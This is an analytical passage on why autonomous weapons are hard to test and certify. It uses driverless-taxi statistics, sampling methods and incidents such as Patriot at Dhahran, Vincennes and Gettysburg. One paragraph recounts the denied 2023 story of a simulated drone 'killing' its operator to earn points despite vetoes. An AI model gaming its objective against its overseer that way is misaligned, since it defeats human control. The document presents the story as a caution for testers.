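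The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found a smaller but still large advantage. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, over about 50 million driverless miles. For the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though on a small sample.

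Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge them separately, even though its total is close to 275 million. That distance would be enough only if there were no deaths at all, and it would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 11 billion miles, or half a century at Waymo's early 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week. A much larger improvement would take fewer miles to show.

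Waymo put its cars on the road before it had this record. It approves each software release through a safety case, and its published results pool many releases. Waymo therefore based its decision to drive without a person on other evidence, and its driving record has since supported that decision. This is encouraging for certification in general, but Waymo could monitor the results and stop the taxis if the results were bad.

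### Why war offers no easy equivalent

Almost every trip a driverless taxi adds to its record ends harmlessly, but an autonomous weapon adds to its record by attacking. If the weapon's true error rate is 1 per cent, an army that relies on combat to measure that rate will attack the wrong people or objects while it collects the data.

Analysts can compare driverless taxis with human drivers because states publish crash and mileage figures for the latter. There are no similar figures for soldiers. A military might count its known mistaken attacks, but it would also need to know how many times its crews looked at a possible target and correctly left it alone. Waymo's miles also come only from urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

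An army could gather some of this evidence without firing. It could run the drone's software during ordinary surveillance flights and record every vehicle the drone would have attacked. If analysts could establish what 10,000 of those vehicles were, they would have a much better estimate of the error rate than any test range could provide. The method works best while people still make the decisions, because the software's mistakes then kill nobody. It can't show how the enemy would respond once the drone started attacking, and the vehicles analysts can't identify may also be the ones that were hardest for the software.

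### Counting evidence from before the trials

The zero-failure formula does not account for what testers already know about the drone. Bayesian statistics lets them start with a *prior*, a statement of how likely they think each possible error rate is, and update it with the trial results.

Suppose engineers judge that their experience with an earlier model is equivalent to 200 clean trials. With the usual mathematical form for such a prior, they start out 87 per cent sure that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 99 more clean trials would make them 95 per cent sure. Counting the earlier experience is legitimate if the new drone resembles the old one in the ways that matter. If its network was trained on new data, or it targets a different vehicle, that experience may provide very little evidence about its error rate.

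Littlewood and Strigini show that when the reliability target is demanding, confidence that a system meets it depends heavily on the prior. If an engineer has no earlier knowledge of a system, 1,000 hours without failure give it only an even chance of running another 1,000. An engineer who concludes from the same test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

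A manufacturer's good record provides less assurance than one might expect. If all n of its earlier products met the standard, and one starts with no opinion about how reliable its methods are, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92 per cent, even if the eleventh product is just like the others.

### Simulating the rare, dangerous cases

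In ordinary trials, testers waste much of their effort on easy encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a civilian lorry half hidden by smoke, and the drone attacks the lorry in 20 per cent of these cases, those attacks add 0.02 percentage points to the drone's overall error rate. In 299 random trials, the testers would probably never see such an encounter.

In a simulator, testers can make half the encounters smoky and correct for it afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. In 1,000 runs, 500 would involve smoke and about 100 would end in a mistaken attack. Since smoke is 500 times as common in the simulator as in reality, testers count each mistake as 1/500. The estimated error rate is (100/500)/1,000, or 0.02 per cent, which is correct. Random simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 mistakes.

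The correction depends on knowing how common the dangerous case is. If smoke actually hides a lorry in one encounter in 50, it contributes 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, 20 times the estimate. The simulated drone must also make the same mistakes as the real one, and the testers must have thought to include smoke.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to measure their fatality rate, so the company has used simulation to study fatal crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo's engineers could use records of real crashes to choose which rare events to simulate, but an army planning for its next war has far less evidence to guide that choice.

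### Testing conditions in pairs

If the armoured-vehicle weapon's errors arise from one condition or from two together, such as smoke at night, testers also don't need to try all 1,024 combinations of the ten conditions, because six set-ups can cover every pair.

The first set-up has none of the conditions. Each condition appears in exactly three of the other five, and no two conditions appear in the same three. Any two conditions therefore appear together at least once, because two groups of three set-ups can't fit into five without overlapping. Each also appears somewhere without the other, and the first set-up covers the case where both are absent. Running 299 clean trials in each of the six set-ups would take 1,794 trials instead of 306,176.

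This is a very efficient way to find faults. But a weapon that fails only when smoke, darkness and a burning wreck occur together might pass the trials in all six set-ups. Twelve set-ups can cover every group of three conditions, but they require 3,588 trials and could still miss a fault that appears only when four conditions occur together. The results also don't give an overall error rate for the war, since the mix of conditions in the six set-ups may be nothing like the mix the weapon will meet.

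### Choosing a modest target

The simplest way to reduce the number of trials is to prove a weaker claim. If crews' true error rate is 2 per cent, 149 error-free trials are enough to show that a weapon's rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock mention another option, a *non-inferiority test*, which is used to show only that the machine is at most slightly worse than people. If the true error rates are 1 per cent for the weapon and 2 per cent for crews, showing that the weapon is at most half a percentage point worse takes about 1,030 trials each for the weapon and the crews, instead of the 2,300 needed to show that it is better.

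British nuclear guidelines offer a precedent for modest reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini report that under these guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add separate protection.

Anyone who sets a modest target error rate for a weapon assumes that the human error rate in the same kind of encounter is known and that the number of remaining errors is tolerable. An authority that sets the rate without knowing how many weapons the army will launch can't tell how many mistakes it is accepting.

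### When every copy has the same fault

All these calculations treat trials as independent, so each one gives fresh information. Suppose instead that a fault makes the drone mistake lorries for radar trucks in a certain low winter light, which occurs on one day in 100. On those days it attacks every lorry it meets, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. Its long-run error rate is 1 per cent.

If the army runs 300 trials over ten days, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of those days has the light, so the drone will probably pass. The formula for independent trials would put its chance of passing at about 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of catching this fault, the testers need to fly on 299 different days, however many flights they make on each. Testing 300 separate drones wouldn't make the fault easier to catch, because they all run the same software, though it could reveal a badly fitted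 camera on one of them.

The same average error rate can also have different consequences in war, depending on whether the errors are independent. If 1,000 drones each met a lorry in a day and erred independently 1 per cent of the time, commanders could expect about ten wrong engagements, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. With the shared fault, there would be no wrong engagements on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the remaining day. An authority worried about this would need to limit the number of errors on the worst day as well as the average.

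A second, separately developed network would probably share some of the first one's mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2 per cent of scenes are hard, and each of two networks gets a random half of the hard scenes wrong and makes no other errors. Each then has an error rate of 1 per cent. If their errors were independent across all scenes, both would be wrong once in 10,000 scenes. Because their errors all fall in the hard scenes, both would be wrong in a quarter of those, or once in 200 scenes overall.

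The army could reduce the harm from a shared fault by launching a few drones first and holding back the rest until it knew what the first ones had hit. Someone would have to examine those results in time to stop the other launches.

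## Why battlefield conditions escape the tests

The formula behind the 299 clean trials treats each trial as a random draw from the encounters that the radar-hunting drone will have in war. Testers can't sample a future war, so they use the range they have, the vehicles they can borrow and the weather during the test weeks. Ten thousand flights over one desert give a very precise error rate for that desert, but if the war differs in a way that affects the drone's mistakes, more flights won't make that rate accurate for the war.

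### Combinations that nobody listed

In February 2007, six US F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, quotes a retired general as saying that the aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the software. The F-22 had first flown almost ten years earlier, but presumably nobody had thought to test for a sudden change of date.

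Testers can easily add the date to a list of test conditions once someone has thought of it, but the list for a camera is much longer because an object can appear at any angle and distance. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, handles familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. They used 30 detailed computer models of objects found in traffic, such as fire trucks and school buses. When they drew the objects from ordinary viewpoints, the network named 83 per cent correctly, slightly better than its 77 per cent on a standard set of photographs. When they turned each object to random angles and moved it to random places in the picture, the network was right 3.09 per cent of the time for the median object.

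A tester who checked only ordinary viewpoints would have found nothing wrong. In some cases, turning the object by about eight degrees changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A second program, trained on different photographs, also failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that the first had got wrong. Retraining on the difficult poses did not help much with new objects of the same kinds, so a tester could not assume that fixing the known failures had fixed the others.

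The 3 per cent figure doesn't predict how a weapon would perform, because the network is now old and the random poses included rare ones, such as upside-down fire trucks. But vehicles do get overturned in war. If an explosion leaves a water tanker on its side in a ditch with its pipes in the air, and a drone has been tested only on upright lorries, the test results don't show how it would classify the tanker.

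### Conditions that change after the trials

Even with a complete list of battlefield conditions, an army may test a weapon in summer and fight with it in winter, or train its network on pictures from one region and send it to another. The weapon scores well on familiar scenes in testing but is then used in scenes that its developers never sampled.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of moving from civilian pictures to military ones. The team, from European research institutes and arms companies, ran eight families of publicly available models on 3,316 video frames from sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, sometimes in snow or rain or partly behind trees. Nobody outside the project had access to the frames, so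 the models could not have been trained on them.

The models only had to find people and vehicles, and did not have to tell a tank from a car. The researchers scored them by average precision, which rises as a model finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best model scored 29.3 per cent, where a perfect score is 100 per cent. On small objects seen from the air, which drones often have to detect, no model scored above 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure.

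Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised one model's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, but lowered its score on views from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. An army that retrained its network for one setting could therefore make it perform worse in another.

None of these models was a weapon, and a manufacturer that trains on its own military pictures should do much better. Some of the low scores came from outlines that left out a tank's gun barrel, an error that might not matter in an attack. The results are better evidence of how much training data matters than of how well fielded weapons perform. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial.

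Other sensors have the same problem. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one detector's score for outlining targets, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.608 to 0.001 across four sets of images. These included satellite images of tiny ships, added to show the effect of a large change in conditions. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection, the ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and new conditions, and larger models were not consistently more robust. An army that buys the network with the best test results may therefore not get the one that would perform best in war.

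Many detectors attach a confidence score to each answer, and these scores can be averaged to estimate how often the answers are right. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that such averages tend to overestimate performance once conditions have shifted. An operator watching a drone's confidence scores might therefore see nothing unusual as its mistakes increased.

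Testers can do better if the new conditions are a different mixture of the old ones. Imagine 1,000 trial encounters, of which 900 took place in open desert, with nine errors, and 100 near villages, with eight. The average error rate is 1.7 per cent. If the fighting moves and 60 per cent of encounters are now near villages, testers can reweight the results they already have:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%

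*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applies a more sophisticated version of this to driverless cars. Test conditions changed from week to week as routes included more U-turns, large vehicles cut in more often and roadworks appeared. After reweighting, estimates from the first period came within 1 per cent of the values measured in two later periods.

Reweighting trial results to match current conditions is a strong reply to the claim that any change in conditions makes old trials worthless. However, it works only if the army has recent data on the conditions the drone is meeting and has tested every important condition at least a few times. If the trials included no snow, for example, the army has no results to reweight when snow falls.

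### An enemy who studies the weapon

Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian jamming reduced its accuracy from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The figures come from an interview with experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity, so they represent one side in the war. If they are roughly right, an earlier accuracy record would have been badly misleading by that summer, even though the problem was with the satellite signals and not the shell itself.

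The American manufacturer Skydio described a similar failure to researchers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Skydio said its X2 reconnaissance drone was built to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed the light jamming of Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed radio frequencies. According to the company, it lost contact with its operators in Ukraine and lost much of its range.

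Random trials measure how often a weakness shows up by chance, but an enemy can exploit it deliberately every day. If there are 200 ways to park and cover a radar truck, and a drone fails to recognise the truck in one of them, it will miss 0.5 per cent of trucks in random trials. An enemy that discovers this arrangement can use it for every truck, and the drone will then miss them all.

A missed radar is mainly a problem for the army that launched the drone, but civilians are in more danger when that army responds by lowering the score at which the drone accepts a match. Suppose an area contains 100 disguised radar trucks and 900 ordinary lorries, and the drone recognises 50 of the radars and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for radars. After the score is lowered, the drone recognises 80 radars but mistakes 5 per cent of the lorries, so the number of lorries at risk rises from nine to 45.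 The original trials could not have revealed this, because the enemy then had no reason to disguise its radars as lorries.

Published evidence on decoys is less precise. In one paper, CSIS lists inflatable tanks and false artillery, which both armies in Ukraine use, among the main difficulties for target recognition. In the same paper, it finds that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both may be true, since software that detects one kind of decoy can fail on another, but CSIS gives no error rate for either finding. It concludes that the software needs constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy adapts.

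The time engineers need to respond depends on the sensor. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Wood, who supports developing autonomous weapons, accepts that military testing is "never really complete" because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine the system.

### Requirements that nobody can write in full

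Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the conduct of war, forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided the person doesn't go on fighting or try to escape. An engineer has to turn that intention into signs a camera can detect. Raised hands are an obvious sign, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them, and a healthy one may raise them to signal to a friend. A white cloth may be a flag or a bandage. Each rule based on such signs needs exceptions, and the exceptions depend on what the person seems to mean.

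A rule for civilians who join in the fighting is just as hard to write. They lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the example of a civilian driving a lorry full of ammunition. He is almost certainly taking a direct part if he is driving to a firing position at the front, but not if he is driving from a factory to a port far from the fighting. The lorry itself may be a lawful target on either journey. The two cases differ in where he is going and what the ammunition is for, but a picture may show neither, and the lorry, load and driver could look identical from the air.

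Developers can train a network on examples instead of writing rules, but someone still has to label the examples. Suppose three military lawyers watch 1,000 video clips of possible surrenders and agree on 850. If the testers drop the other 150, the network's score covers only the clear cases. If they settle those 150 by majority vote, the network gets full marks for siding with two lawyers against the third. Either way, the testers see a high score on an agreed answer key, but in the field the weapon will also encounter people whom trained lawyers would disagree about.

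Software can also satisfy a written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Wood discusses a story from June 2023 in which a simulated US Air Force drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences and "killed" its operator for vetoing attacks. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the officer who told the story said it was a thought experiment. The story still shows why testers have to look for behaviour that the requirements don't cover, though it is not evidence about real drones.

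Supporters of certification can avoid part of this difficulty by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only equipment. The radar-hunting drone doesn't need to decide whether a driver is taking part in hostilities if it may attack only military radars, but the crew may be standing beside the radar, trying to surrender.

### What the field reports from Ukraine measure

The war in Ukraine should be the best source of evidence on how target recognition performs outside a test range. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets on their own. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues wrote that AI handled narrow jobs, such as the last few hundred metres of an attack, while people kept control of lethal decisions. Some newer drones seem to do more. Soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that their Bumblebee drones can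 pick out a particular target and attack it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

Most published performance figures come from people with a stake in them. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Other figures come from Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, and from *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

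| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| From 300 m to about 1 km, or 2 km in the best conditions | Distance at which drones recognise targets | Belligerent and manufacturers, through CSIS |
| 1 km | Distance at which the ZIR targeting kit detects and locks on to a target | Manufacturer, through CSIS |
| From 10–20% to 70–80% | Successful strikes after adding autonomous navigation | Belligerent and manufacturers, through CSIS |
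| From 30–50% to about 80% | Accuracy of small attack drones after adding AI | Kirichenko |
| 2.2 seconds | Time to detect Russian equipment | Belligerent, through UNITED24 Media |

None of these figures measures how often a weapon engages the wrong target. The two success rates start from different baselines, and the first describes navigation, which gets a drone to its target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. CSIS concludes that target recognition works well in controlled environments but loses precision in a real war, where fog, darkness and dense streets interfere with even good sensors.

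Soldiers seem aware of the problem. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that people on both sides are wary of autonomous drones, partly because a drone could misidentify and kill their own troops.

An attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how little evaluators can learn from a success rate. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the New York Times, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software was meant to choose the final target using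 what it had learned about propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and nobody has published how the drone was tested. If their account is right, the immediate failure was in steering past an obstacle, not in recognising a tank. A table that recorded only hits and misses would list the attack as a miss and omit the three deaths.

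Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage. This should help developers because it addresses the lack of military images that held back the models in the European study. But the footage shows the places, vehicles and tactics of only one war.

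### What a mathematical proof about a network covers

If trials can't sample every condition, engineers might hope to use *formal verification* to prove that a network will behave correctly. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input within stated bounds.

Take the very small network from the discussion of flight software, which labels an object a truck if 0.8 times its length plus 0.6 times its height is above 8. An engineer wants to prove that it will give this label to every object between 7.8 and 8.4 metres long and between 3.8 and 4.2 metres high. Both weights are positive, so the lowest score belongs to the shortest and lowest object:

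0.8 × 7.8 + 0.6 × 3.8 = 8.52

This is above 8, so the network labels every object in the range a truck. The proof covers infinitely many sizes, which no amount of testing could do. But the proof is still correct even though the network also gives that label to an advertising hoarding 8 metres long and 4 metres high.

Larger networks are much harder to verify. Many contain units that pass on a positive number unchanged but turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two possible states, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations of states, and verification software has to rule out most of these without examining them one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of that size designed to help drones avoid mid-air collisions. The networks took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state useful properties in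 physical terms. For example, they could require a network to advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

A colour picture 640 pixels wide and high, the size that Liezenga and colleagues used, consists of about 1.2 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write down which combinations of them show a tank. Engineers usually prove only that the label on one photograph stays the same when every number varies by a small amount. This protects against sensor noise, but it is much less useful when a vehicle has turned by ten degrees, because many of the numbers then change by far more than the proof allows.

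Such a proof also doesn't depend on the label being right, because it concerns only the network's calculations and not what the object actually is. If the drone's network mistakes a photograph of a water tanker for a radar truck, a successful proof shows that the network will make the same mistake on every slightly lighter or darker version of the photograph.

### Checking the simulator against real trials

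DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in early 2025 that testers had been able to test the F-35 fighter adequately only with a simulator, because they could not set up dense enough enemy defences in the open air. It also wrote that dedicated operational tests alone were not enough for complex AI. It wants testers to draw on exercises, earlier trials and simulations as well, and to validate the simulations with live data.

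Matching totals do not show that the simulator correctly predicts individual approaches. The drone might find the radar truck in 48 of 60 approaches on the range and in 48 of the same 60 in the simulator. If 10 of the approaches that succeeded on the range failed in the simulator, and 10 that failed on the range succeeded in the simulator, the results would differ in a third of the approaches. The averages match only because the simulator's errors cancel out, and they may no longer cancel out when testers change the weather.

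Alcorn and colleagues took more care than this with their computer-drawn vehicles. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 most realistic, then compared their drawings with real photographs in 116 matched pairs. They also found real photographs of vehicles in odd positions that the network got wrong, and reproduced those positions with their models. A weapons tester could similarly pick a few of the failures a simulator predicts and stage them on the range.

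Testers most need a simulator for conditions they can't stage, such as dense air defences, new jammers and burning towns. They have no live data from these conditions to check the simulator against, so they have to assume that if it is accurate in ordinary scenes, it is also accurate in extreme ones. They can check that assumption against data from a real war, but by then the weapon may already be in use.

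### The case of missiles at sea

Supporters of certification can reply that all these difficulties come from expecting a weapon to do too much. Wood gives Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, as an example of an autonomous weapon that navies have used for decades. Its radar measures an object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship, so Phalanx doesn't need to recognise a vehicle under netting. Very few civilian objects approach a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound.

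The gap between trial and battle is much smaller for a system that defends a ship against missiles. Engineers can write most of the requirement in numbers, and the open sea has much less clutter than a town. Testers can fire real missiles and target drones at an unmanned vessel. The enemy can change a missile's speed or path, but the missile still has to reach the ship. Nobody has to judge whether a missile is surrendering or taking part in hostilities.

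Even when a weapon has a narrow task, such as defending a ship against missiles, the gap between test and battlefield conditions widens if friendly aircraft are nearby or the ship is close to a busy coast. Patriot batteries also had the task of stopping incoming missiles when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The enemy can also pressure the navy to widen the task. Kostiuk and colleagues describe attack drones that became cheaper, stealthier and harder to jam as the war in Ukraine went on. Some fly no faster than a light aircraft. A navy that wants its guns to stop these drones has to accept slower objects as targets, and more of the objects that meet the new rule will be harmless. The trials against fast missiles would provide little evidence about those objects.

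On land, the radar-hunting drone could get some of the same advantage by attacking only vehicles transmitting a particular military radar signal. Ordinary lorries and water tankers don't transmit one, so this would prevent many mistaken attacks. The enemy could respond by switching off its radars or using decoy transmitters. Even a genuine signal contains no information about the villagers standing next to the truck.

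## What tested weapons have done in war

There is little public evidence on how weapons like the radar-hunting drone have performed in war. Air and missile defences, many of which can select and engage targets by themselves, have a much longer record because armed forces have used them in combat for decades. Their task is usually easier than the drone's. When they have failed, official investigators have often been able to study recordings and question the people involved.

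### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

The US Army designed Patriot, a mobile air-defence system, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Army designed it for targets flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and for batteries that would run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. The Army later adapted Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War it faced Iraqi Scud missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour, and batteries guarding airfields and cities stayed in one place and ran for days.

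When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and searches only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If it finds the object there, it treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply by 0.1, a number with no exact binary form, much as a third has no exact decimal form. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. GAO calculated how the error grew:

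| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the range gate had shifted so far that Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so it would have been only about 11 metres for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour and a battery that had run for four hours. Tests of Patriot's original task would probably not have revealed the fault.

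On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery protecting Dhahran air base in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar searched the wrong area for an incoming Scud, and the battery never fired. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

The Army already knew about the fault. Two weeks earlier, Israel had sent the project office data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials corrected the software within five days, but they assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for so long, and they did not work out when Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how many hours was too long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

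The deaths at Dhahran came from a failure to fire rather than a wrong engagement. A person's judgment about the Scud would not have helped, because the battery wasn't tracking it. But someone who knew about the 20-hour limit could have prevented the failure by restarting the system in time.

### Patriot over Iraq, 2003

In the invasion of Iraq twelve years later, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against missiles that home on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

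Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery classified it as an anti-radar missile and fired at it, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and attacked it.

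Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,500. That error rate would look excellent in a test report, and testers would need about 61,000 flights without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was lower. But there were about 4,500 friendly sorties for every enemy ballistic missile, so even with that low error rate, two of the 11 objects Patriot fired at were friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports this as 18 per cent of engagements and calls it unacceptable. The radar-hunting drone would have the same problem on roads with thousands of lorries for every radar truck.

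Part of the trouble was the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft. An "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system sends a coded radio query to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The Defense Science Board found that the secure military version performed very poorly. It called this "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same thing, and it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed. Communication links were also weak, which could leave a battery with little information beyond its own radar data.

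The Board also criticised how crews operated Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, though it would make sense during a heavy missile attack, when people couldn't keep up. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radar missiles were very broad because they covered many types used around the world. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

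The crew's acceptance of the classification fits the research on automation bias, but the Army had also taught them to accept it. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a crew trained to question the classification would have performed. The Defense Science Board also warns that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The airliner was climbing from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and the ship's combat system, Aegis, measured its altitude correctly.

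The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the incident almost minute by minute. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and one of its two guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard to keep the other pointed at them. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and it didn't answer radio warnings. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

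The mistake began with an IFF reading. A crew member selected the airliner on his console but for almost 90 seconds left the IFF equipment set to receive signals from around the airfield, while the airliner flew away. He received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. After that, key members of the air-defence team were convinced that they were watching an F-14.

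The ship's recordings show the airliner at about 12,950 feet and climbing when the ship fired its first missile. Several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet, and some had reported it descending. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on these reports without checking his own display, which would have shown the airliner climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that some of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they already believed, a pattern the investigation calls "scenario fulfillment".

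Fogarty found that the captain acted prudently on the information he had, but might not have fired if he had relied solely on the ship's data system. This official finding that people made a tested machine's output worse supports those who would trust the machine.

Aegis might also have made the wrong decision on its own. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. If someone had programmed it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield and ignored warnings, it would have shot down the airliner too, even with a perfect altitude reading.

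The investigation also found weaknesses in the equipment. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for use on the open ocean, but the Persian Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Fogarty suggested that future missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners.

The commander of the frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft correctly. He saw it at about 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat, based on its course relative to his ship, its lack of detectable radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and earlier experience. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in the gun battle. This suggests that the conditions in which people decide matter a great deal, and a navy can change some of them.

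### USS Gettysburg, 2024

By December 2024, the Navy had used Aegis for decades. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions in service, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Early on 22 December, after Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones and cruise missiles at US ships in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg mistook returning F/A-18s for more cruise missiles.

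The ship fired two missiles. The first hit an F/A-18 after the two people aboard had ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently. Its connection to Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty didn't know the IFF system wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Some on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

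The captain decided to fire, so the incident does not directly test automatic engagement. But if Aegis had fired automatically using the same faulty identification data, it could easily have made the same mistake.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors across the carrier's strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The Navy had trained and certified these crews to challenge a mistaken decision, but they did not. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

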